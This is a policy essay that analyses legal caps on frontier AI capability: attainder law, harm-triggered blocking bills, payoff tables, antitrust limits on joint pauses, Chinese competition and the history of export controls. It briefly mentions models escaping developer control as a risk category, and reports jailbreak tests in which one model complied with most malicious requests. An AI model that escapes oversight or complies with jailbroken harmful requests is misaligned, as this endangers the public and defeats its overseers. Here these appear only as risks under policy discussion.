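Article I of the Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that single out a person for punishment without a trial. Courts decide whether a burden is punishment by asking whether it resembles historical punishments such as banishment, whether it reasonably serves some other purpose, and whether the legislature meant to punish.

Companies that challenge a law for naming them usually lose. In 2017 Congress barred federal agencies from using products made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. A federal appeals court upheld the law in 2018 because it protected government networks and left Kaspersky free to sell to everyone else. A federal judge in Texas ruled similarly in 2020 against the Chinese company Huawei, which had challenged a law that kept federal agencies and their contractors from using its equipment.

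The law in TikTok's case went further because it threatened the company's entire American business. The appeals court rejected TikTok's claim that the law was a bill of attainder, partly because the owner could avoid a shutdown by selling the app. The Supreme Court considered only the free speech claim. A cap that named one American developer and gave it no way to comply would be harder to defend than any of these laws. Companies sometimes win such cases. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a New York law that made the utility Con Edison bear the cost of an outage at its nuclear plant.

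The attainder clause restrains legislatures, so a company that an official has singled out must rely on other arguments. Anthropic did so after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments* notes that Anthropic won a preliminary ruling on 26 March 2026.

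The later rulings were split, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

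The California ruling shows that if an official restricts a company after a dispute with it, a judge may look for a bad motive even when the official gives a plausible security reason. The appeals ruling suggests that the same reason may be enough under another statute and before other judges.

### A model as a yardstick

A law that banned all models more capable than Claude Fable 5 would name an Anthropic product without punishing Anthropic. The company could keep selling Fable 5, and the limit on more capable models would apply equally to Anthropic and Google. If anything, using its model as the reference would favour Anthropic. Congress may even name a person if it has a good reason. In 1977 the Supreme Court called former President Nixon "a legitimate class of one" when it upheld a law that put his papers in government custody.

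The distinction is less clear when only one company has a model above the reference. Suppose Congress had chosen GPT-5.5 Pro as the reference in June 2026, when only Fable 5 ranked above it on Epoch AI's index. The wording would have been general, but the ban would have applied to a single company's product. If legislators had also complained during the debate about that company's "recklessness", as officials did that month, the law would have looked a lot like punishment. A reference would be easier to defend if several companies had already passed it, or if none had reached it yet.

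### Blocking a model for the harm it may do

Anthropic favours a trigger based on harm. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares advanced models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposes a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. The government could block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks in any of four areas: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. In its summary of the same name, Anthropic calls for authority "beyond what exists in current law". The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

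The draft bill that Anthropic later took to Congress was narrower. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill leaves out automated research, the fourth risk in the June proposals.

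According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to present its evidence to a judge of the federal district court in Washington, who would decide whether to issue the order. No other department or official could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same measure of harm but puts the decision in different hands.

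| | Reference-model cap | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a block | The model outscores X | Imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Who decides | A testing office | The Commerce Secretary, with court review afterwards | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
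| What Commerce must prove | Nothing about harm | That the risk is imminent, if the developer asks for a hearing | That the risk is imminent, before any block |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, without warning if the danger was too urgent to give one. A final order would last 90 days and could continue only if the Secretary made a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to lift either order once the risk had passed. An order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the blocked model's outputs, so a developer could not evade it through distillation. One weakness is that the bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and it lets officials raise that threshold but mentions no power to lower it as training becomes more efficient.

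### The critics' case

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Stanciuc reports two more complaints. Evaluators could certify themselves without a licence, and Bullock expects them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". An Anthropic spokesperson said that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. Anthropic later admitted that the part overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

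The framework listed court enforcement among several possible safeguards against overreach. But it also suggested that a regulator might block a company's next models because the company had skipped a required evaluation, without having to prove that a disaster was near. It proposed exploring licences for evaluators and warned about companies seeking out lenient evaluators.

Hashim is probably right about existing law, at least if Commerce's export powers are as wide as Lutnick claimed. In June Lutnick needed only a letter to act, but under the draft Commerce would have had to convince a judge that the bypass in Fable's safeguards threatened imminent catastrophe. On the public evidence, it would probably have lost. Anthropic may think that result correct, and it has a point, because Lutnick sent the letter without a hearing.

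Requiring a court order need not cause much delay, since American courts can issue temporary orders within hours. The word "imminent" is the larger obstacle. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon next year may not pose an imminent risk today, and by the time Commerce can prove that the risk is imminent, someone may have copied the weights. The FRONTIER Act's test uses the same word, but the Secretary could act first and defend the decision later.

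A capability trigger avoids that problem because the Office needs only a test result. But it is harder to defend against the free-speech objection than a harm trigger, which restricts only models that officials can link to a particular danger.

A legislature could use capability to decide which models need examination before release, and harm to decide which of them to block. Amodei writes that the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, perhaps relatively soon, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures than those he proposes.

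## Effects on competitors inside and outside the limit

A cap that stops one company also changes the prospects of competitors with less capable models. The effects depend on whom the law binds and whether it forbids training or only release.

### Two developers six months apart

Suppose developer A's best model scores 160 on a capability index, and the legislature makes it the reference model. Without the limit, A and its competitor B would each gain 14 points a year, the frontier's recent pace on Epoch AI's index. B is six months behind, so it starts at 153.

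| Rule | Start | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | A 160, B 153 | A 167, B 160 | A 174, B 167 |
| Training cap on A only | A 160, B 153 | A 160, B 160 | A 160, B 167 |
| Training cap on both | A 160, B 153 | A 160, B 160 | A 160, B 160 |
| Release cap on both: models on sale | A 160, B 153 | A 160, B 160 | A 160, B 160 |
| Release cap on both: internal models | A 160, B 153 | A 167, B 160 | A 174, B 167 |

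If the law caps only A, B catches up at month six and then leads. At month 12 the strongest model in the world scores 167 instead of 174, so the law has delayed the frontier by six months. That was A's original lead, and a cap can't hold the frontier still for longer than the best developer outside it needs to catch up. The Anthropic Institute wrote in June 2026 that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else, as quoted by Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

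If the law forbids companies A and B to train models more capable than the reference model, A loses its lead over B. A therefore has more reason than B to oppose the cap or to lobby for a more capable reference model.

Under a release cap, customers see two equally capable models from month six onwards, but A is still seven points ahead internally. If A uses its stronger internal model for research, its lead may even grow. An investor or regulator who looked only at products would think A had lost its lead.

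### Lifting the cap

Suppose the legislature repeals the training cap on both companies after a year. During that year, both buy chips to serve customers, and those chips can also train models. Their researchers also test new ideas on small models. Leading developers' training compute grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022, and by Epoch AI's main estimate, better algorithms multiplied the effect of that compute by 2.8 a year. If both trends continued under the cap, the first training run after the repeal could use the equivalent of 14 times as much compute as the last run before the cap.

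A might then go from 160 to somewhere near 174 in one step. Nobody would have been able to test a model at 165 first or see how customers used it. The two companies would also start from the same level, so each would have a strong reason to begin immediately. The jump would be even faster after a release cap, because A could start selling its 174-point model the same day.

The real jump would probably be smaller, because ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones, and nobody could have tested them on large models during the cap. Researchers would also have had weaker models to help them.

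The AI Futures Project calls the unused computing power "dry tinder" and worries about it most after an international agreement, which might last for years. The group thinks it matters less for a US limit, which it expects could gain only about a year. Its plan for an international agreement includes "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase adapted from nuclear deterrence.

The blogger wolajacy, who opposes any pause, predicts the opposite problem in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026). wolajacy argues that progress depends on better chips and rising investment, and that investors frightened by a pause may not come back. A pause would then probably bring an "AI winter", with little left to drive progress except the slow improvement of chips. Investors do have a lot at stake, with roughly 40% of the US stock market tied to hopes for AI in July 2026, according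 to Axios.

Which prediction is right depends largely on what investors expect. If they know the cap will end in a year, they'll keep paying for data centres and chips will accumulate. If they think it may be permanent, they'll fund only what existing models' earnings can justify. Under a cap, unlike a full pause, companies could go on selling models up to the limit, and might earn enough to justify a good deal of data-centre construction.

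A legislature could avoid the jump by raising the limit gradually. If the limit rose by 2 points a month from 160, while the unrestricted level kept rising from 174 at the old pace, the limit would stop restricting anyone after about 17 months. Both companies would dislike the wait, but testers would see the intermediate models.

### When restraint holds

A payoff table shows why the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* thought competition made it hard for one company to slow down alone. The numbers are invented and give each company's yearly profit in billions of dollars, minus the expected cost of accidents.

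| | B stays below the limit | B exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| A stays below the limit | A 8, B 8 | A 2, B 12 |
| A exceeds it | A 12, B 2 | A 5, B 5 |

Companies A and B would each earn $8 billion a year if both stayed below the limit and $5 billion if both exceeded it, so both prefer the first outcome. But they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each earns more by exceeding the limit whatever the other does. If B stays below the limit, A can earn $12 billion instead of $8 billion by exceeding it. If B exceeds the limit, A can earn $5 billion instead of $2 billion by doing the same. Restraint by A alone is unstable because it costs A $3 billion a year and B has no reason to copy it.

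A law can change the result. Let p be the chance that the authorities detect a breach and F the penalty, in billions of dollars. If B obeys, A earns 8 by obeying and expects 12 − pF from a breach. Obeying is better when

pF > 4

or, as with the fines discussed earlier, when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Since breaking the rule gains less when B has broken it too (3 instead of 4), a penalty that passes this test makes obedience the better choice in both cases.

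Each company must also believe that its rival faces the same odds of being caught. If A thought that B could hide a training run from the inspectors, A would expect B to exceed the limit. A large enough penalty would still keep A below the limit, but A's profit would be 2, and it would soon ask the legislature to repeal the limit.

The gain may also be much larger than 4. A company that expected the forbidden model to automate its research might value it at hundreds of billions of dollars, more than any fine it could pay. Inspectors would then have to stop the training run, because the threat of punishment afterwards would not deter the company.

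Companies might manage without a regulator if they meet the same choice every year and each threatens to race for good once the other cheats. Obeying earns 8 a year, while cheating earns 12 once and 5 a year after that. If a company values each year's profit at a fraction d of the previous year's, obeying pays when

8/(1 − d) > 12 + 5d/(1 − d)

which is true when d is above 4/7, or about 57%. Most companies are more patient than that. But the threat works only if a rival can see the cheating and still catch up. The AI Futures Project thinks that trusted risk assessments could make this kind of gradual de-escalation possible, and calls it very fragile because one defection could restart the race.

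Amodei describes another way to change the payoffs, which he calls a race to the top. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and writes that those companies then "become much more interested" in the practice. In the table, a good reputation would have to be worth more than $4 billion a year to replace the penalty. Recruiting might well persuade a company to publish its safety tests, but seems much less likely to persuade it to give up its best product.

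In September 2026 the leading companies nearly made a joint promise of restraint. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's call for pacing on the day he made it. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed slowing down.

On 29 September Huang, Amodei, Elon Musk and the leaders of Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that it commits the companies to internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee that reads the auditors' reports. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on capability, so F in the table is close to zero.

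The media scholar David Karpf had made this objection to Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and bank supervisors two weeks earlier, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He points out that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The accord allows for such penalties, since it suggests that its steps might later become law.

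### OpenAI's delayed launch of GPT-5.6

The June 2026 order against Anthropic at first seemed to limit only Anthropic. With Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, OpenAI could have released its next model, GPT-5.6, to customers who had just lost the best alternative.

The White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. On 26 June, two weeks after Commerce's order on Mythos 5, OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 in three sizes, called Sol, Terra and Luna, to around 20 organisations approved by the government, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Commerce partly lifted its order the same day, according to Reuters' *US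 eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

OpenAI complied reluctantly. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and from people who defend computer systems. After CAISI ran more tests, the company announced a public launch for 9 July. The White House denied having approved anything. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an official as saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

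The episode suggests that a government can hold back a second company as well as the first, at least briefly. OpenAI gave up about two weeks of general sales while its main rival was weak. The threat of an order like the one given to Anthropic may have helped persuade OpenAI to wait, although Axios' source said the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models.

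It is also the closest officials have come so far to using a reference model in practice, if Axios' source was right that GPT-5.6's resemblance to Mythos prompted the request. OpenAI reported that Sol was about level with the earlier Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws. But officials published neither a score nor a margin, so no other developer could have worked out whether its own model was over the limit.

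Two weeks is too short to show whether B would overtake a capped A. Both companies kept training throughout, and OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5. The restriction, like the order on Fable, ended without any change to the model's capability, so it worked more like a safety review than a cap.

The government also treated the companies differently, giving Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties and OpenAI a request. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) quote Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, who calls the result an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules". Other critics told them that a system without published criteria or appeals lets the government decide which companies reach the market. Members of the House had asked the Commerce Department about equal standards a week before the GPT-5.6 preview. A written cap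 would answer part of this complaint, since officials would have to run the same test on both models.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic voluntarily postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

If all of A's progress had stopped for six weeks, a six-month lead would have shrunk to about four and a half months. But by Lifland's median estimate, dangerous capabilities arrive only two to three days later, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime.

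Investors didn't seem worried either. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors may have agreed with the AI Futures Project that the delay was small, or liked something else in the announcement.

This is weak evidence of how much a binding cap would hurt a company. Anthropic chose the length of the delay and knew when it would end, and nothing prevents it from training a much stronger model in January. Under a cap, the next model would remain illegal however long the company waited. The estimate of two to three days also comes from a model and doesn't account for how rivals respond.

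The estimate is more useful as a warning about what happens when a cap ends. If research can make up for almost all of a six-week delay, it could also make up for much of a longer one. A training cap that didn't restrict research would then limit capability while in force, but lose much of its effect soon after repeal.

### Competition below the ceiling

Once several companies had models at the limit, none of them could win customers with a more capable one, so they would compete on price, speed and the products they build around their models.

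OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 shows how a limit could leave room for cheaper models. Terra performs about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. If GPT-5.5 had been the reference model, the limit might have blocked Sol but would probably have allowed Terra, depending on the test.

| GPT-5.6 model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens | Cost of a task with 100,000 tokens in and 10,000 out |
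|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | $5.00 | $30 | $0.80 |
| Terra | $2.50 | $15 | $0.40 |
| Luna | $1.00 | $6 | $0.16 |

OpenAI charges twice as much for Sol as for Terra because Sol is better. A cap that banned Sol would remove that premium. OpenAI could recover some of it by charging for speed. It announced that hardware from the chip company Cerebras would run Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, fast enough to write a 30,000-token answer in 40 seconds.

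Customers whose needs the reference model already meets would gain most. The price of running a model at a given level of performance has been falling ninefold a year, by the slowest estimate used in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025). At that rate, an 80-cent task would cost about 9 cents a year later. Prices might fall more slowly under a cap, since companies make many cheap models by distilling stronger ones.

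Companies behind the leader would also gain. A third developer that was a year behind A at the start would catch up at month 12. Companies with cheap chips, exclusive data or a large existing customer base would do better than those whose main asset was the best research team. The leader and its investors would lose, as would customers, such as software defenders or medical researchers, with problems that only a stronger model could solve.

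### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to protect itself. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of pursuing it by spreading fear about AI. When Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to "lock in its own dominance".

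The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares developers of open AI models to manufacturers of generic drugs. Makers of patented drugs might help design an approval process so costly that no generic ever reached the market. The article argues that safety would be the excuse for doing the same in AI.

Anthropic's defenders point to Amodei's proposals. Lawfare notes that he repeatedly calls for lighter burdens on small companies behind the frontier. His November essay also proposes that federal law be mainly a minimum that states may exceed, and that compliance not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both positions. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the reverse. However, the draft bill that Anthropic had taken to Congress only weeks earlier would have overridden state laws so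 broadly that the company promised to rewrite it.

One way a cap would affect newcomers is through the cost of compliance. If testing and record-keeping cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, and one with $100 million would spend 10%. Legislators can largely fix this by exempting companies whose models are far below the limit.

The other effect, on start-ups, is harder to fix. A start-up with few customers and little money usually has to offer something much better than the established product, and the cap forbids this once the established product reaches the limit. The start-up could still offer a cheaper or faster product, but large companies with their own chips have the advantage there. Claude 3 Opus, which made Anthropic a serious rival to OpenAI in 2024, could not have overtaken GPT-4 under a cap set at GPT-4's level.

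However, it would be strange for the leader to want a cap set at its own best model, because that would give everyone else time to catch up. The accusation fits better if the company asking for a cap is about to lose its lead, or expects testing costs that its rivals can't afford. It also fits rules against open-weight release, which would remove some of the cheapest competition.

Karpf also distrusts Amodei, but because he thinks the industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, yet notes that Amodei did not delay Anthropic's stock market flotation despite his worries. Karpf expects rules that are too weak for Anthropic, whereas Sacks fears that Anthropic will secure rules that are too strict for other companies. Both concerns are reasons to let someone other than the leading company choose the reference model.

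### Why companies can't easily agree on a limit themselves

If all the leading developers would be better off obeying a common limit, they might try to set one by contract, but this could be illegal in the United States.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn some kinds "per se", without hearing any justification. Agreements to restrict output are a standard example. Felstead, a researcher on AI policy and antitrust law, points out that a joint pause is, in form, a promise between competitors not to develop or sell certain products.

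The danger depends on how the companies arrange the limit. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the others stop developing similar models until someone finds a fix.

| Arrangement | Would it restrain rivals? | Antitrust risk, in Felstead's view |
|---|---|---|
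| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Hardly | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Partly | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still reduces another's output |
| The companies sign a formal agreement with each other | Yes, if they can verify it | High, possibly illegal per se |

Verification, a duty to notify the other parties, and penalties for cheating would make an agreement work. They correspond to p and F in the payoff condition. But these provisions are also the best evidence that an illegal agreement exists.

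The companies could argue that they were protecting the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where a professional association had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court called the defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient with companies worried about catastrophic AI. But a company lawyer would first have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government promised not to.

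The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have been considering new guidance on collaboration between competitors. They could use it to explain when a joint pause should be fully examined instead of automatically treated as illegal. The White House accord probably carries less antitrust risk than a pause, since it commits companies to audits and does not restrict what they may build.

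A statutory cap would largely remove the antitrust problem that self-regulation raises, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors. Felstead considers an act of Congress the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. He also opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies, which could use safety as cover for ordinary collusion.

### Chinese developers

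An American cap would put Chinese companies in B's position, since no American law would stop them at month six. The AI Futures Project estimates the US lead over China at about four to eight months. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) estimates it at "at least several months" and stresses the uncertainty.

How long China would take to catch up depends on how much of its progress comes from the United States. Chinese developers distil American models and use methods that American researchers discovered. If the Americans stopped building stronger models, Chinese developers would have none to distil and fewer new methods to copy or steal. The next table divides the US lead by the pace China could sustain on its own.

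| Chinese pace if US progress stopped | Catch-up time from 4 months behind | From 6 months behind | From 8 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| Two-thirds of the current pace | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| Half | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| One-third | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |

The AI Futures Project estimates about a year, which implies a pace between a third and two-thirds of the current one. The estimate assumes that the United States halts. Under a release cap, or a training cap that did not restrict research, American companies would still discover methods that others could steal.

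The group's second argument is about model theft. American companies can't yet keep out a determined foreign government, so if they race ahead, China might steal their best models almost as soon as they finish training them. If they slowed down and used the time to improve security, they might have a larger lead when it mattered most. If China came close to overtaking them, the government could lift the limit.

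Anthropic's paper argues nearly the opposite, that the United States and its allies should increase their lead to between 12 and 24 months by tightening controls on chips and stopping distillation. Its reasons are that whoever builds the most capable systems will shape the rules for using them, and that the Chinese government would use them for repression and military advantage. If a Chinese laboratory had built Claude Mythos Preview first, China would have been first to use the model's ability to find software flaws.

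The paper also claims that a close race is bad for safety because companies with a rival just behind them feel pressure to skip tests, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic cites US government tests in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. It expects talks with China to be more productive if the United States negotiates from a position of strength. Lifland instead wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate.

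Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories stay close because of distillation and evasion of the chip controls. This is also the reason to expect an American cap to slow them, so the two sides agree on how those laboratories keep up. They differ over what would happen if the government could stop distillation by other means. In that case, Anthropic could have the longer lead it wants without a cap, and a cap would only shorten that lead.

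The US lead in chips also makes a temporary cap less risky than the gap between American and Chinese models suggests. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If the United States kept that advantage during a cap, its companies could probably regain a lost lead in models fairly quickly. A long cap would be riskier, because China could use the time to build its own chip industry.

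Amodei's position has moved somewhat closer to the AI Futures Project's since May. He still opposes letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, but he now also favours slowing down, along with export controls and talks with China. Lifland doubts this is enough. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead allows, and therefore probably requires an international agreement such as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. According to a comment published with the employees' letter, pacing "works only if it is done internationally".

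### Open weights from abroad

A foreign developer could also make a model above the limit available in the country by publishing the model's weights. If a Chinese company released an open-weight model that scored 5 points above an American cap, American cloud companies could not lawfully offer it, but anyone with enough hardware could download and run it. An American start-up that fine-tuned the model would be breaking the law, while a competitor in Singapore would not.

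If a foreign model above the limit were free to download, Congress could punish people for using it, which would mean searching private computers, or it could allow its use and leave American developers selling less capable models. The law could also require the limit to rise whenever a foreign model passed it, but Chinese developers would then in effect choose the American limit. The AI Futures Project suggests a similar adjustment for its risk threshold, which the government would relax if China accelerated and could tighten if China introduced comparable rules.

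According to Anthropic's paper, Chinese laboratories seem to be withholding the weights of more of their best models. That would give American users access to fewer weights, but it would not narrow the gap between what a capped American company and a Chinese one could build.

### When capability becomes cheap

Over a longer period, the outsiders include people with very little money. Gundlach and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argue that "meek" models made on small budgets will eventually come close to the best ones. They begin with a scaling law:

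loss = 1.7 + 1070/C^0.155

C is the amount of training compute, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and 1.7 is the loss that would remain no matter how large C became. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above 1.7, so each successive increase lowers the loss by a smaller amount.

The paper compares a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts at the same budget and multiplies it by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (a factor of 1.4 a year) and better algorithms (2.8), so $1,000 buys 3.9 times as much effective compute each year. The formula then gives these results:

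| Years after the start | Loss with a constant $1,000 | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

The leader pulls ahead for a little over three years. The gap then closes because the leader has almost no loss left to remove, even though by then it spends thousands and later millions of times as much. The gap closes even faster for people who only want to run a model, because running costs fall so quickly.

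The evidence for this is mixed. When the researchers compared commercial models priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens with the best models at any price, they found that the scores were converging. When they compared small models with large ones, the difference seemed constant or growing, and they call the data inconclusive.

They also admit that the argument applies only to models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. Developers now do much of their training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, and with text written by other models. A model trained this way can go beyond its human examples, so it may still have more to learn at a loss of 1.7. The frontier has advanced faster since 2024, which suggests that this exception has become important. A small difference in loss can also decide a contest, such as one between an attacker and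 a defender.

For a capability cap, the argument depends only on the less controversial claim that the cost of reaching a fixed point behind the frontier keeps falling, even if the frontier never slows down by itself. If that cost falls 3.9-fold a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in about three and a half years and $1,000 in about eight and a half.

More people would then be able to break the law. If three companies can afford a forbidden run and each independently has a 95% chance of obeying for a year, the chance that all three obey is 86%. With 50 such developers, it is 8%. The payoff condition also gets harder to meet, because inspectors are less likely to notice a small run and a developer with few assets has little to lose from a fine. The gain from breaking the rule may shrink if a model just above the old limit has become ordinary, but that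 would not deter someone who wants the model for an attack.

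## Comparison with export controls on computers, encryption and chips

US export controls have set limits on the speed of computers, the length of encryption keys and the performance of chips, and officials have had to change all of these limits over the years. Unlike a capability cap, which restricts what anyone may build or release, an export control restricts who may receive a product that its maker can freely build and sell at home.

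| | Export control | Capability cap |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Foreign recipients | The developer, wherever its customers are |
| Quantity measured | A specification, such as operations per second, that the maker knows before production | A model's test results, or training compute as a proxy |
| Point of inspection | The sale or shipment, and sometimes a later visit to the buyer | The data centre during training, or the testing office before release |
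| Licence route | The exporter applies to send an item to a particular customer | None, unless the law allows exemptions |
| Effect on domestic rivals | All keep the home market and lose the same foreign customers | The leader has to stop, and those behind it can catch up |

The most important practical difference is that export controls allow officials to license individual sales. They can approve the sale of a computer to a hospital in Norway and refuse to let a weapons laboratory buy the same machine. A cap on model capability applies whoever the customer is, so a government under pressure from developers can do little except raise the limit.

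Export controls also let the maker of a product keep improving it. When the United States stopped Nvidia from exporting its best chips to China in 2022, the company kept designing faster ones for other markets. A training cap would stop the equivalent work on AI models. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was an export control in the sense that it let the company keep improving its models, although Americans also lost access to two of them.

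### Computers: a limit that doubled every year

In the 1990s the Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS, and required a licence to export machines above a set limit. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) gives the limit as 195 MTOPS in 1992 and 1,500 in 1994. In 1996 officials sorted countries into four tiers by risk. The table shows how the limit changed for civilian buyers in the third tier, which included China, Russia and India.

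| Date announced or introduced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Between 1992 and 2002 the limit doubled about once a year, because ordinary products kept exceeding it. Most new desktop computers in 2004 were rated at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1996 limit would by then have applied to many home computers. A notice in the Federal Register (2000) justified the 28,000 MTOPS limit on the grounds that computers up to that speed were widely on sale, which made it "a realistic and enforceable control level".

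The limit's rise to 190,000 MTOPS reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip. One Itanium was rated at 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them was rated at 190,000. Officials had in effect chosen that server as a reference machine and set the limit so that companies could export it.

But a computer remains just as useful to a weapons designer after it becomes common. Engineers designed the F-22, the most advanced American fighter of the time, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, and the 1996 limit already allowed seven times as much. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, found that officials had raised the limits in 1996 without analysing the threat from selling such computers to countries of concern. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that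 the justification for raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS also focused on availability.

Regulators could easily treat a capability cap the same way. A legislature might set the cap at model X because anything stronger could help attackers shut down a hospital's computers. If the regulator later raised the cap because many companies could build stronger models, the risk to hospitals would remain.

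### Clusters and a new formula

A limit on single computers did not cover what people could build by connecting several. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that clusters of readily available computers had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for one machine was 28,000. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, had built a cluster. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory pointed out that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without the manufacturer's software people had to schedule jobs by hand. The limit therefore still caused some inconvenience that a determined government could tolerate.

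AI developers could do something similar by combining several lawful models that check each other's work and together outperform model X. A cap on each set of weights separately would not cover the combined system, so the Office would have to test the whole system that a company uses or sells.

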